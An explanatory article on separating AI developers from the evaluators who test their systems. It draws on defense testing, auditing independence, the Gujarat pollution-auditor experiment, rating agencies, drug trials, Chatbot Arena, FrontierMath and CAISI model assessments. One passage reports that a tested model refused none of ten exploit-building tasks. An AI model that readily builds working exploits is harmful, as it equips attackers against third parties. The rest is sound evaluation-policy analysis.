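# Separating AI Developers from Evaluators in Government Research and Testing Programs

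## What does it mean to separate developers from evaluators?

Governments that pay for new technology, or worry about its dangers, often have one group build a system and another judge it. The developer is the company, laboratory or contractor that builds the system, and the evaluator is the person or body that tests it and reports what it does. The Pentagon has had a separate office overseeing realistic tests of weapons since 1983. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that other people write. Since 2023, several governments have also set up institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These arrangements differ a great deal, though people call nearly all of them independent.

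A hypothetical case shows why developers and evaluators should be separate. A defense agency pays a university team to write software that finds vehicles in drone footage, and will fund the team for another year if the software finds at least 90 percent of them. The same team chooses the footage, runs the software, counts the hits and writes the report.

That report can be wrong even if nobody on the team lies. Someone must decide whether a truck half hidden by a tree counts as a vehicle, whether to throw out the run in which the camera iced over, and whether a score of 89 calls for one more run. Each choice is defensible, but the team's jobs depend on all of them favoring the system. NASA requires outside checks of its most important software for much the same reason. Its *Software Independent Verification and Validation* warns that developers may have conflicts of interest or unintentional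 biases when they assess their own work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarizes a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, made the complaint about AI firms: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Biased reporting is only half the trouble, because the team also knows the test. Suppose the footage contains 400 vehicles and the software's true detection rate is 88 percent, just short of the target. A single version then has about a 12 percent chance of scoring 90 or better by luck. If the team tries twenty versions, none really better than the others, and reports the best one, the chance that at least one passes is above nine in ten, and the best score will average about 91. (This assumes that the versions make unrelated errors. Real versions share many of their errors, which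 shrinks the effect, but a team can also fit its software to the footage on purpose, which enlarges it.)

Biased reporting and tuning to a known test need different solutions. If developers have tuned a system to a test, an outside evaluator who reruns that test will get an inflated score, even if they report it honestly. Sequestered test data, which developers never see, prevent this tuning, but they don't prevent biased reporting by an evaluator who wants the system to pass. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes a voluntary program that uses both an outside evaluator and hidden data. NIST runs other people's models on blind data in a closed environment, which makes the test material less likely to have leaked into training.

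### Testing, evaluation and conflicts of interest

A test produces measurements, and an evaluation judges what they mean for a decision. The Air Force has long made a similar distinction, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), with testing defined as collecting data and evaluation as comparing expected with actual performance. Different people can do the two jobs. An agency without enough laboratories may do the evaluation itself but let the developer run the test, in which case it depends on the developer for all the data it evaluates.

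The Pentagon also divides testing by purpose. Developmental testing happens during design, usually with the developer, to find and fix faults and to check the system against its specifications. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it works for its purpose. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives the legal definition of operational testing as a field test of an item's effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". For the drone software, a developmental test might measure detection at a given altitude and resolution. An operational test would have tired analysts use the software on a night shift with a poor data link.

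Developmental testers work closer to the developer than operational testers do. Military test centers check whether a system meets its requirements while working closely with the program buying it. Each service also has an independent operational test organization, overseen by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an official with statutory authority.

The sponsor is the body that pays for the work and wants the answer. Sponsors often lack the staff to do all the evaluation themselves, so they hire contractors, who also have other customers. An organizational conflict of interest arises when a contractor's other work could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage. *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs US government purchasing, bars agencies from hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers,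 or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". In one of its examples, a firm that directs the engineering of a submarine's power plant may not supply parts for the power plant, though it may sell fire-control equipment for the same submarine. In another, a firm that helps a regulator process license applications should not advise the applicants at the same time or for a reasonable period afterwards.

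An agency head can waive any of these rules in writing. The rules also cover only contracts, so they do not apply to a government program manager who wants the program's own system to pass. In January 2025, three agencies proposed clearer definitions in the Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), which would also have let contracting officers accept a risk of impaired objectivity when the expected benefit outweighed it. A later overhaul of the regulation did not adopt the proposal, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

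One way around the problem is to use a technical organization with few other commercial interests. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) works mainly for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. A nonprofit or university usually runs it, though the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* also allows an industrial firm to run one. The center gets unusual access to government and supplier data, including trade secrets. In return, it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. This access and independence make it well placed to judge a contractor's work, but the sponsor funds the center and manages its use, which makes it harder for the center to say that the sponsor's favorite program is failing.

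### The five dimensions of separation

Like an FFRDC, most evaluators are independent in one respect and dependent in another. A committee that studied Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of outside software checking. Its National Academies report, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, divides independence into three parts, all of which NASA still requires. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the software and that they form their own understanding of it, preferably with their own tools. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls their budget.

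Public auditors worry about two further matters, what the auditor may see and who controls the report. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), a statement of principles from the international organization of national audit offices, includes unrestricted access to information and the freedom to decide what to publish and when. Combining the engineers' list with the auditors' gives five things to check in any arrangement:

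- whom the evaluator answers to
- who pays
- who staffs it
- what it may see
- who controls publication and use of the findings

Four of the five closely match the legal protections in *Independence*, part of the government auditing standards issued by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Those protections keep the audited body from abolishing the auditor or interfering with its scope, timing or reports. They also give the auditor access to records and officials and control over its own hiring and firing, and they require the agency to explain any removal of the chief auditor to the legislature. They don't cover funding, but GAO elsewhere counts restrictions on an auditor's funds as a form of undue influence.

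An evaluator can be independent in one dimension but not in another, as three hypothetical cases show. A test office reports directly to a minister, has its own budget and hires its own staff, but the developer shows it only a slide deck. A university laboratory has every log file and can publish freely, but the developer decides each year whether to renew its grant. A government laboratory has money, staff and data, but its report goes to the program manager, who files it without circulating it. Most people would call all three independent, yet in each case the developer or the program can still keep bad news from reaching anyone.

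The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the center's director, outside the Shuttle program, so the National Academies committee judged it managerially independent. But the Shuttle program office supplied part of the safety office's money for checking software. National auditors can face a similar mismatch. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) gives the example of an audit office with a broad mandate and too little money to carry it out.

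An evaluator can also be independent of one party but not another. GAO requires auditors to be independent of the party responsible for what they audit, but does not require the same independence from whoever ordered the audit. A government evaluator can therefore be fully independent of the company whose system it tests and still be open to pressure from its own political superiors.

### Degrees of separation

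The arrangements below run from least to most separate. The entries are typical, and a contract or a statute can change any of them.

| Arrangement | Answers to | Who pays | Who picks the staff | What it may see | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test their own work | The development manager | Developer | Developer | Everything | Developer |
| Separate team in the same organization | A different manager | Developer | Developer | Nearly everything | Developer |
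| Contractor that the developer hires | The developer, as client | Developer | Contractor | What the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
| Contractor that the government hires | The agency | Agency | Contractor, within conflict rules | What the agency can obtain and share | Agency |
| Government office with its own statute | Agency head or legislature | Legislature | The office | What the statute lets it demand | The office, within the statute |

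Checkers who sit inside the development team depend on their own diligence for any independence, and they risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions", as the National Academies committee put it. Moving them to a separate team helps somewhat. IBM, which wrote Shuttle software, had its developers and checkers report to different parts of the company. A separate team within the company already knows the system and costs less than outsiders, but it shares the developers' habits and is likely to miss the same problems.

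Frontier AI companies mostly evaluate their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are frontier developers, the companies' internal teams assess both what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and outside assessors complement that work "where appropriate".

A contractor hired by the developer offers an outside view but has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would allow private auditors of AI companies, but with safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and company, and standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to having the company pay for the audit, which suggests that they do not think the other safeguards are enough.

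If the government hires the evaluation contractor, the developer can't fire it, but the program office may still be able to. The outside firms that checked Shuttle software reported to NASA at the same level as the firms that wrote it, so a program manager short of money could cut checking to protect development. The Navy went further with its Trident submarines by having one naval laboratory write the software and a separate one check it. A statute adds a different kind of protection because a program manager cannot repeal it.

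The table is ordered by control, which is a poor guide to how much an evaluator learns. An in-house team with full logs may find a fault that a statutory office could never find with only a demonstration copy.

### What separation costs

The people who built a system usually know it best. An evaluator who isn't allowed to use them has to learn the system from scratch or hire others with similar experience, who may be scarce and may have worked for the developer. Any rule that excludes people with ties to industry will also exclude some who would know where to look for problems.

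Air Force representatives told the Shuttle committee that the farther the checkers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach developers. They also said that outside checking had caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that the mere presence of capable checkers made developers more careful. They were describing their own organization's practice and gave no counts, but the trade-off seems plausible. A fault that a colleague points out during development might take an afternoon to fix, while the same fault in a formal report six months later may require reopening a finished design.

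Separate evaluators repeat some of the developer's work. If they borrow the developer's simulator, an error in it can hide an error in the system, so technical independence requires them to build a second simulator or test the borrowed one. To try to limit this duplication, the Pentagon tells programs to combine contractor and government tests where they can, which saves money but reduces the separation.

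Finally, a developer will hesitate to show outsiders the trade secrets or security weaknesses it would show its own staff. Confidentiality agreements help, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team. But each of these restrictions leaves fewer people able to check the audit's conclusion.

The Pentagon's division of testing is, in effect, a compromise among these drawbacks. Testers cooperate closely with developers during development, when quick feedback is most useful, and an independent evaluation comes near the end. But the Defense Science Board found that final operational assessments can come years after a program fixes its requirements, by which time an adversary's weapons may have improved. AI makes the division harder to maintain because developers retrain a model as conditions change, so there may be no finished system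 for a final evaluation. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that Air Force test processes that strictly separate developmental from operational testing fail when testers apply them to AI. A retrained model needs fresh testing, and an evaluator who works at a distance from the developers and tests only once will be judging a version that users no longer have.

### Government as buyer and as guest

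How much separation a government can insist on depends on what it can withhold. When it buys a weapon or funds a research team, it can write testing, access and the right to publish into the contract before work begins. The Pentagon also uses test results in deciding whether to start production, so a developer that resists testing risks losing the order. A contract can even help its holder obtain proprietary information from other companies, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation has rules for contractors that use "the leverage of the contract" in this way.

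The government usually needs the developer's permission to test a frontier model, because a private company paid for the model, owns it, and can release it without selling the government anything. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically share non-public information with outside assessors under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They were writing about third-party assessment in general, but a government institute that tests by agreement and cannot compel developers to cooperate is in much the same position. Such an institute may have its own chief, budget and staff, and so look very separate on three of the five dimensions, while the developer decides what it sees and has a say in what it publishes.

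Governments buy AI, and Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defense. This would give governments some of a buyer's leverage, so they would depend less on the developer's permission to test. The amount of leverage would depend on how much the developer wants the contract. The Navy has a lot because it is the only customer for a Trident submarine, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of other users can turn a government down.

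## Do evaluators report differently when the developer does not choose or pay them?

Suppose a company hires an auditor every year and can switch auditors whenever it likes. The auditor finds a problem. Reporting it would lose the client, whose future fees are worth $300,000. If the auditor hides it, a regulator has a 10 percent chance of catching the false report and would then fine the auditor $1 million, so the expected fine is $100,000. An auditor who cares only about money will hide the problem, because doing so earns $200,000 more on average than reporting it.

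More generally, such an auditor shades the report if the value of repeat business exceeds the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the company keeps choosing the auditor, the regulator must catch more than 30 percent of false reports, or raise the fine above $3 million, to make honest reporting more profitable. If someone else assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the auditor's future income no longer depends on pleasing the company. Shading the report then earns the auditor nothing extra and still carries an expected fine of $100,000, so honest reporting is more profitable.

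Central assignment works less well when testing is expensive. If the tests cost $150,000, an auditor with a guaranteed fee can skip them, invent the results and still come out $50,000 ahead after the expected fine. Doubling the chance of detection to 20 percent would make running the tests cheaper than faking them. Central assignment removes the auditor's reason to flatter the client, but someone still has to check the auditor's work.

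The model leaves out auditors who are honest against their own interests and auditors who favor a client without noticing. The best experiment on how much incentives matter in practice took place in factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The rules already had safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But most of the plants were textile plants, where a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

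Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions. Of the 473 plants in the final sample, 233 were under the new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges back-checked a sample of those plants too, which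 gave the researchers a second measurement for both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The back-checks found that 59 percent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

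The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, while the back-checks found only 14 percent in that range.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and fifteen in the second, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that had not hired it. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, the gap in reported compliance was 18 percentage points, slightly more than the 15 points across all auditors. The new system attracting more honest auditors is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view, which the researchers attribute to Max Bazerman and coauthors, that auditors close to a client find impartiality psychologically impossible, because a change in incentives removed most of what had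 kept these auditors from reporting violations.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and giving those plants less weight shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This pattern is consistent with how the regulator treated violations, because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where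 readings were more than ten times the limit.

The experiment does not show which reform produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably fail alone. Back-checks are a weak threat if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find clients, and auditors can accept higher pay without measuring anything. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomized. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing an auditor's incentives as a whole, and weaker evidence that taking the choice of auditor away from the company would be enough.

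Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, well below their estimate of the benefits. But they followed it for only two years, and they note that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but later charged the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

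*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's had already switched to charging issuers when S&P did so, so its ratings of the same bonds serve as a control for changes in the economy. Moody's gave the higher ratings before S&P switched, but the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and borrowers' interest rates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. As the auditor model would predict, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

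Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their ratings also became more optimistic, and the more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. Bonsall attributes these results to the better access to private information that an agency gets from a contract with the issuer. If that is right, at least some of the higher ratings were deserved.

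The trade-off between independence and access arises here too, and the 1970s data don't resolve it. The increase was concentrated in certain bonds, which looks like favoritism, but weaker borrowers may also be the ones whose private information matters most. Later evidence points more towards favoritism. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who found that an issuer-paid agency's ratings diverged more from an investor-paid agency's when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of complex debt and found that its internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's eventually settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities.

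### Drug and device trials

Drug companies often pay for the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared such trials with trials that had other sponsors. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

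Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent trials found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 percent of the industry-sponsored trials did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

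By the usual standards, the industry trials were at least as sound as other trials. They assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their written conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane attributes the favorable findings to biases that the standard checks do not catch. For example, a company might run a well-designed trial but compare its product with a weak competitor or choose a dose that favors its product.

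Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so the ratio may also reflect differences between the products. A company that pays for a large trial has usually seen promising early data, and its drug may be better than the average drug in an independent trial. The association varies by field. Five of eleven studies in surgery found it, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. In a review of 67 infant-formula trials, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, 80 percent of industry trials reached positive conclusions, against 64 percent of independent ones. That ratio is very close to Cochrane's, but the review found no statistically significant link. With only 11 independent trials, it could hardly have detected an effect of that size.

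### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The evidence about AI is newer and weaker. Nobody has run an experiment on AI evaluators like the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors, so the best available evidence comes from disputes over particular tests and from comparisons between developers' scores and those obtained by others.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models using scores calculated statistically from visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Developers do not pick the questions or count the votes, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some could test many versions in private and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.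 It found none from academic laboratories.

They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a more realistic test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, so a developer who could see both scores would know which version to release.

Arena, the organization that runs the site, correctly replied that the error margins on the identical copies' scores overlapped. With margins of about 20 points on each score, a gap of 17 would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. But this doesn't address the complaint that a developer can keep whichever of two scores is higher by chance.

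The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report two gains from their simulation, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. Arena objects that the result depends almost entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, which fades as new users vote on the released model. Arena also says that any developer may test privately, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

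New votes can correct a lucky score, but they don't reveal unpublished scores. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena didn't address this point in its reply. Arena's own account of Llama 4 supports the worry about selection. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version separately.

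Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. This is a reason for caution about their simulation and their charge of favoritism, but the private testing itself is not in dispute. Arena was separate from the developers in that it ran the test, but it let them control which results the public saw.

### Who owned FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of them, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

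Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch was to withhold. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

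Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. After a contractor complained publicly, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in a comment on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or inflated its score. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself on the withheld problems. An outsider who saw an independent group's name on the benchmark would not have known that this check was missing. Epoch had its own staff and could publish its own evaluations, but OpenAI had paid for the test, had seen most of the answers and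 had a say in when the public found out.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Direct comparisons are rare because few developers publish outside results. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation, and 22 copied at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, where the testing conditions may have differed.

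In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing center for frontier models, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. V4 scored 90 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. V4 trailed by more on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46 percent and Opus scored 63.

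DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model's training may have included material close to the public tests. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. CAISI also had an interest in the result, since a US agency has reasons to find that a Chinese model is behind. It committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones that V4 did well on, but someone still had to choose which tests to include.

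In a second, similar case, the Chinese company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved building working software exploits, and the model refused none of them. CAISI's main contribution was to run tests that Z.ai had left out, or at least had not reported.

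Developers can also report favorable scores without intending to mislead. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small models that turn text into numbers for search and similar uses. These models take a short written instruction, which developers can word as they choose for the benchmark. They tried around 40 reasonable wordings for each of 11 tasks. Most models' published scores were above the median for those wordings, although some were well below it. One model could move up from fifth place to third by using its own best wordings while the others kept their defaults. A developer might report whatever worked best during development without thinking of it as selection.

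### Are factories and drug trials a fair comparison?

A pollution reading has a true value, which a second team can check with the same instrument a week later. An AI evaluator has to decide which tasks to set, how long the model may work, how hard to try to draw out its abilities and what counts as dangerous. Fabricated readings in Gujarat may therefore be a poor guide to honest disagreements about a language model. The 80 percent figure doesn't apply to AI evaluation, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors or countries.

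Fabrication is probably a smaller problem in AI, at least for released models and public tests, because other people can rerun the tests, as CAISI did with GPQA. Before release, most outsiders can't do this because they don't have the model. Judgment calls give an evaluator more room to favor a client than fabrication does, and they leave less evidence. AI is closer to the drug trials in this respect. A developer that reports accurate scores on tests it chose is like a sponsor that runs a sound trial but chooses a comparison that favors its drug.

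Reputation might do more to discipline evaluators in AI, where there are only a few prominent developers and testers. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they say that, without regulatory oversight, this has not kept reporting reliable in the United States. The rating agencies were among the best-known evaluators in the world and still settled cases over inflated ratings.

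A better objection is that many AI evaluators don't depend on fees from developers. A government institute has a public budget, so in the auditor model its future fees are already zero. But it may need the developer's permission to test the next model before release. If it values that access as much as the hypothetical auditor valued $300,000 in fees, it has the same reason to soften a finding, and the central funding that some people propose for AI evaluators would not remove that reason. The auditors in Gujarat did not depend on plants' goodwill for access, because the law required the audit and the state could close a plant that failed to submit one and cut off its water and electricity.

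## How do DARPA and IARPA programs keep graders apart from the teams they grade?

A research agency can get access to a system more easily than an AI institute can, because it pays the developer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, often fund one set of teams to build something and another to grade it. The graders don't need the developers' goodwill or money, but they do need the goodwill of the agency's program manager, who also wants the program to succeed.

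### The common task method

In the 1950s and early 1960s, US agencies spent heavily on translating Russian by computer. A National Academy of Sciences committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding ended. Three years later, Pierce complained in a published letter that speech recognition researchers spent a great deal of money and learned little that was certain.

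DARPA's speech research program of 1971 to 1976 aimed for software that could handle 1,000 words with less than 10 percent error, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target. But the teams had worked on different tasks, and Harpy's restricted grammar left it far fewer possible words to choose from at each point than some rivals had. It was hard to tell how much of Harpy's lead came from the easier task, and DARPA did not fund a successor program for years.

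When DARPA returned to speech recognition research in the 1980s, it gave the teams the same recordings and the same measure of success. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, scored their software on recordings the teams had not heard. The main measure, word error rate, is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says 100 words and the software gets six wrong, misses three and inserts one, the error rate is 10 percent.

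This combination of shared data, a fixed measure and an outside scorer became known as the common task method, and NIST has run many such evaluations since. It partly answered Pierce, because a sponsor could see whether errors were falling without trusting anyone's demonstration. But someone must choose the task and the measure, and after a poor choice researchers can spend years improving a score that matters little to users.

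### From solicitation to final test

A DARPA program starts with a solicitation, a public document that describes a problem and invites proposals. The solicitation for *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) concerned software for decisions on which experts disagree, such as which casualties to treat first when there are too few medics. Because these decisions have no agreed right answers to score against, DARPA proposed to measure how closely the software shared the attributes of trusted human decision-makers, such as their appetite for risk, and whether a closer match made people more willing to let the software decide.

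DARPA split the work into four technical areas. Teams in the first area would describe human decision-makers mathematically and score how well software matched them. Teams in the second would build the software, those in the third would evaluate the work of the first two, and those in the fourth would advise on policy. DARPA calls every funded team a performer, including the evaluator. A team could bid for several areas, but DARPA would not let a performer in either of the first two also do the evaluation. DARPA chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology for the first area and Kitware and Parallax for the second (DARPA, 2023). It chose CACI, a large government contractor, for the evaluation.

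The solicitation also set preliminary targets for each phase. In the main test, triage professionals would compare answers from the new software, a baseline version and an experienced human, without knowing which was which, and say which they would trust to make the decision. The first-phase target was for them to prefer the new software to the baseline 60 percent of the time. The solicitation gives the second-phase target as 85 percent in one place and 80 percent in another.

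DARPA let the evaluator choose the number of participants, which affects how likely the new software is to reach 60 percent by chance. If the professionals have no real preference, this would happen about a quarter of the time in a test with 20 independent comparisons, but less than 3 percent of the time with 100.

The baseline is a weaker point in the design because DARPA asked the developers to supply it. DARPA suggested they could do this by switching off the part of their software that represented human attributes. A developer could make its new software look good by supplying a poor baseline. Hiding the source of each answer from the professionals would not prevent this, so the evaluator would have to check the baseline.

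The first phase was to last 24 months, with an early evaluation to refine the metrics, a dry run by month 16 and a final evaluation by month 19. DARPA would decide around month 21 which teams to keep. The evaluator had up to 45 days to report, so the final results would arrive just before that decision. A team could also lose its place if DARPA ran out of money for the program.

In the meantime, DARPA wanted the evaluator to work with the developers, helping to review their test scenarios and negotiating the agreement under which all the teams would share data. The head of the evaluation team later gave a joint presentation with researchers from BBN and Kitware, whose work the team was grading (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*). Such collaboration is ordinary in a research program, where the evaluators are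 scientists with their own results to publish, though it would look odd in a financial audit.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

Federal purchasing law recognizes three kinds of organizational conflict of interest. *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, from the US law firm Schwabe, lists them as unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. All three could arise in a program like In the Moment. An evaluator might see a developer's unpublished methods and use them in a later bid against that developer, grade its own software, or write the requirements for a future purchase to fit a product it sells.

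Federal purchasing rules offer only weak protection against a company both building and grading software in a research program. The Federal Acquisition Regulation bans companies from evaluating their own offers (*9.505-3 Providing evaluation services*), but that ban doesn't cover tests of research software midway through a program. The regulation's broader principles about bias still apply, but a contracting officer must award the contract to the winning bidder unless the conflict "cannot be avoided or mitigated". A company that wanted to do both jobs could therefore propose to keep its two teams apart internally. DARPA was also willing to fund its In the Moment program through grants and other agreements that the regulation doesn't cover.

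The ban in the solicitation is simpler and stricter. It applies to every kind of award, and a bidder can't avoid it by promising to separate its teams. But it covers only one competition, and a DARPA manager could leave it out of the next solicitation. By contrast, Congress has banned weapons contractors by statute from most involvement in operational tests.

The recent rewrite of the procurement regulations has not closed this gap. It left out the January 2025 proposal, which Congress had ordered in December 2022, and the regulators said they would address that proposal separately, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. A similar proposal from 2011 was never finalized, and the government withdrew it in 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law blog. In March 2026 the ban on evaluating one's own offers still had its old wording.

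### AI Quantified

Kitware, one of the developers in In the Moment, is the evaluator in another DARPA program. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) invited mathematicians to develop theories that predict how well an AI model will do on problems it has not been tried on. A second group would test the predictions on real models. At the simplest level, a prediction has to come within 5 percent of the measured result. If a model solves 80 percent of a new set of problems, the theory should have predicted between 76 and 84 percent.

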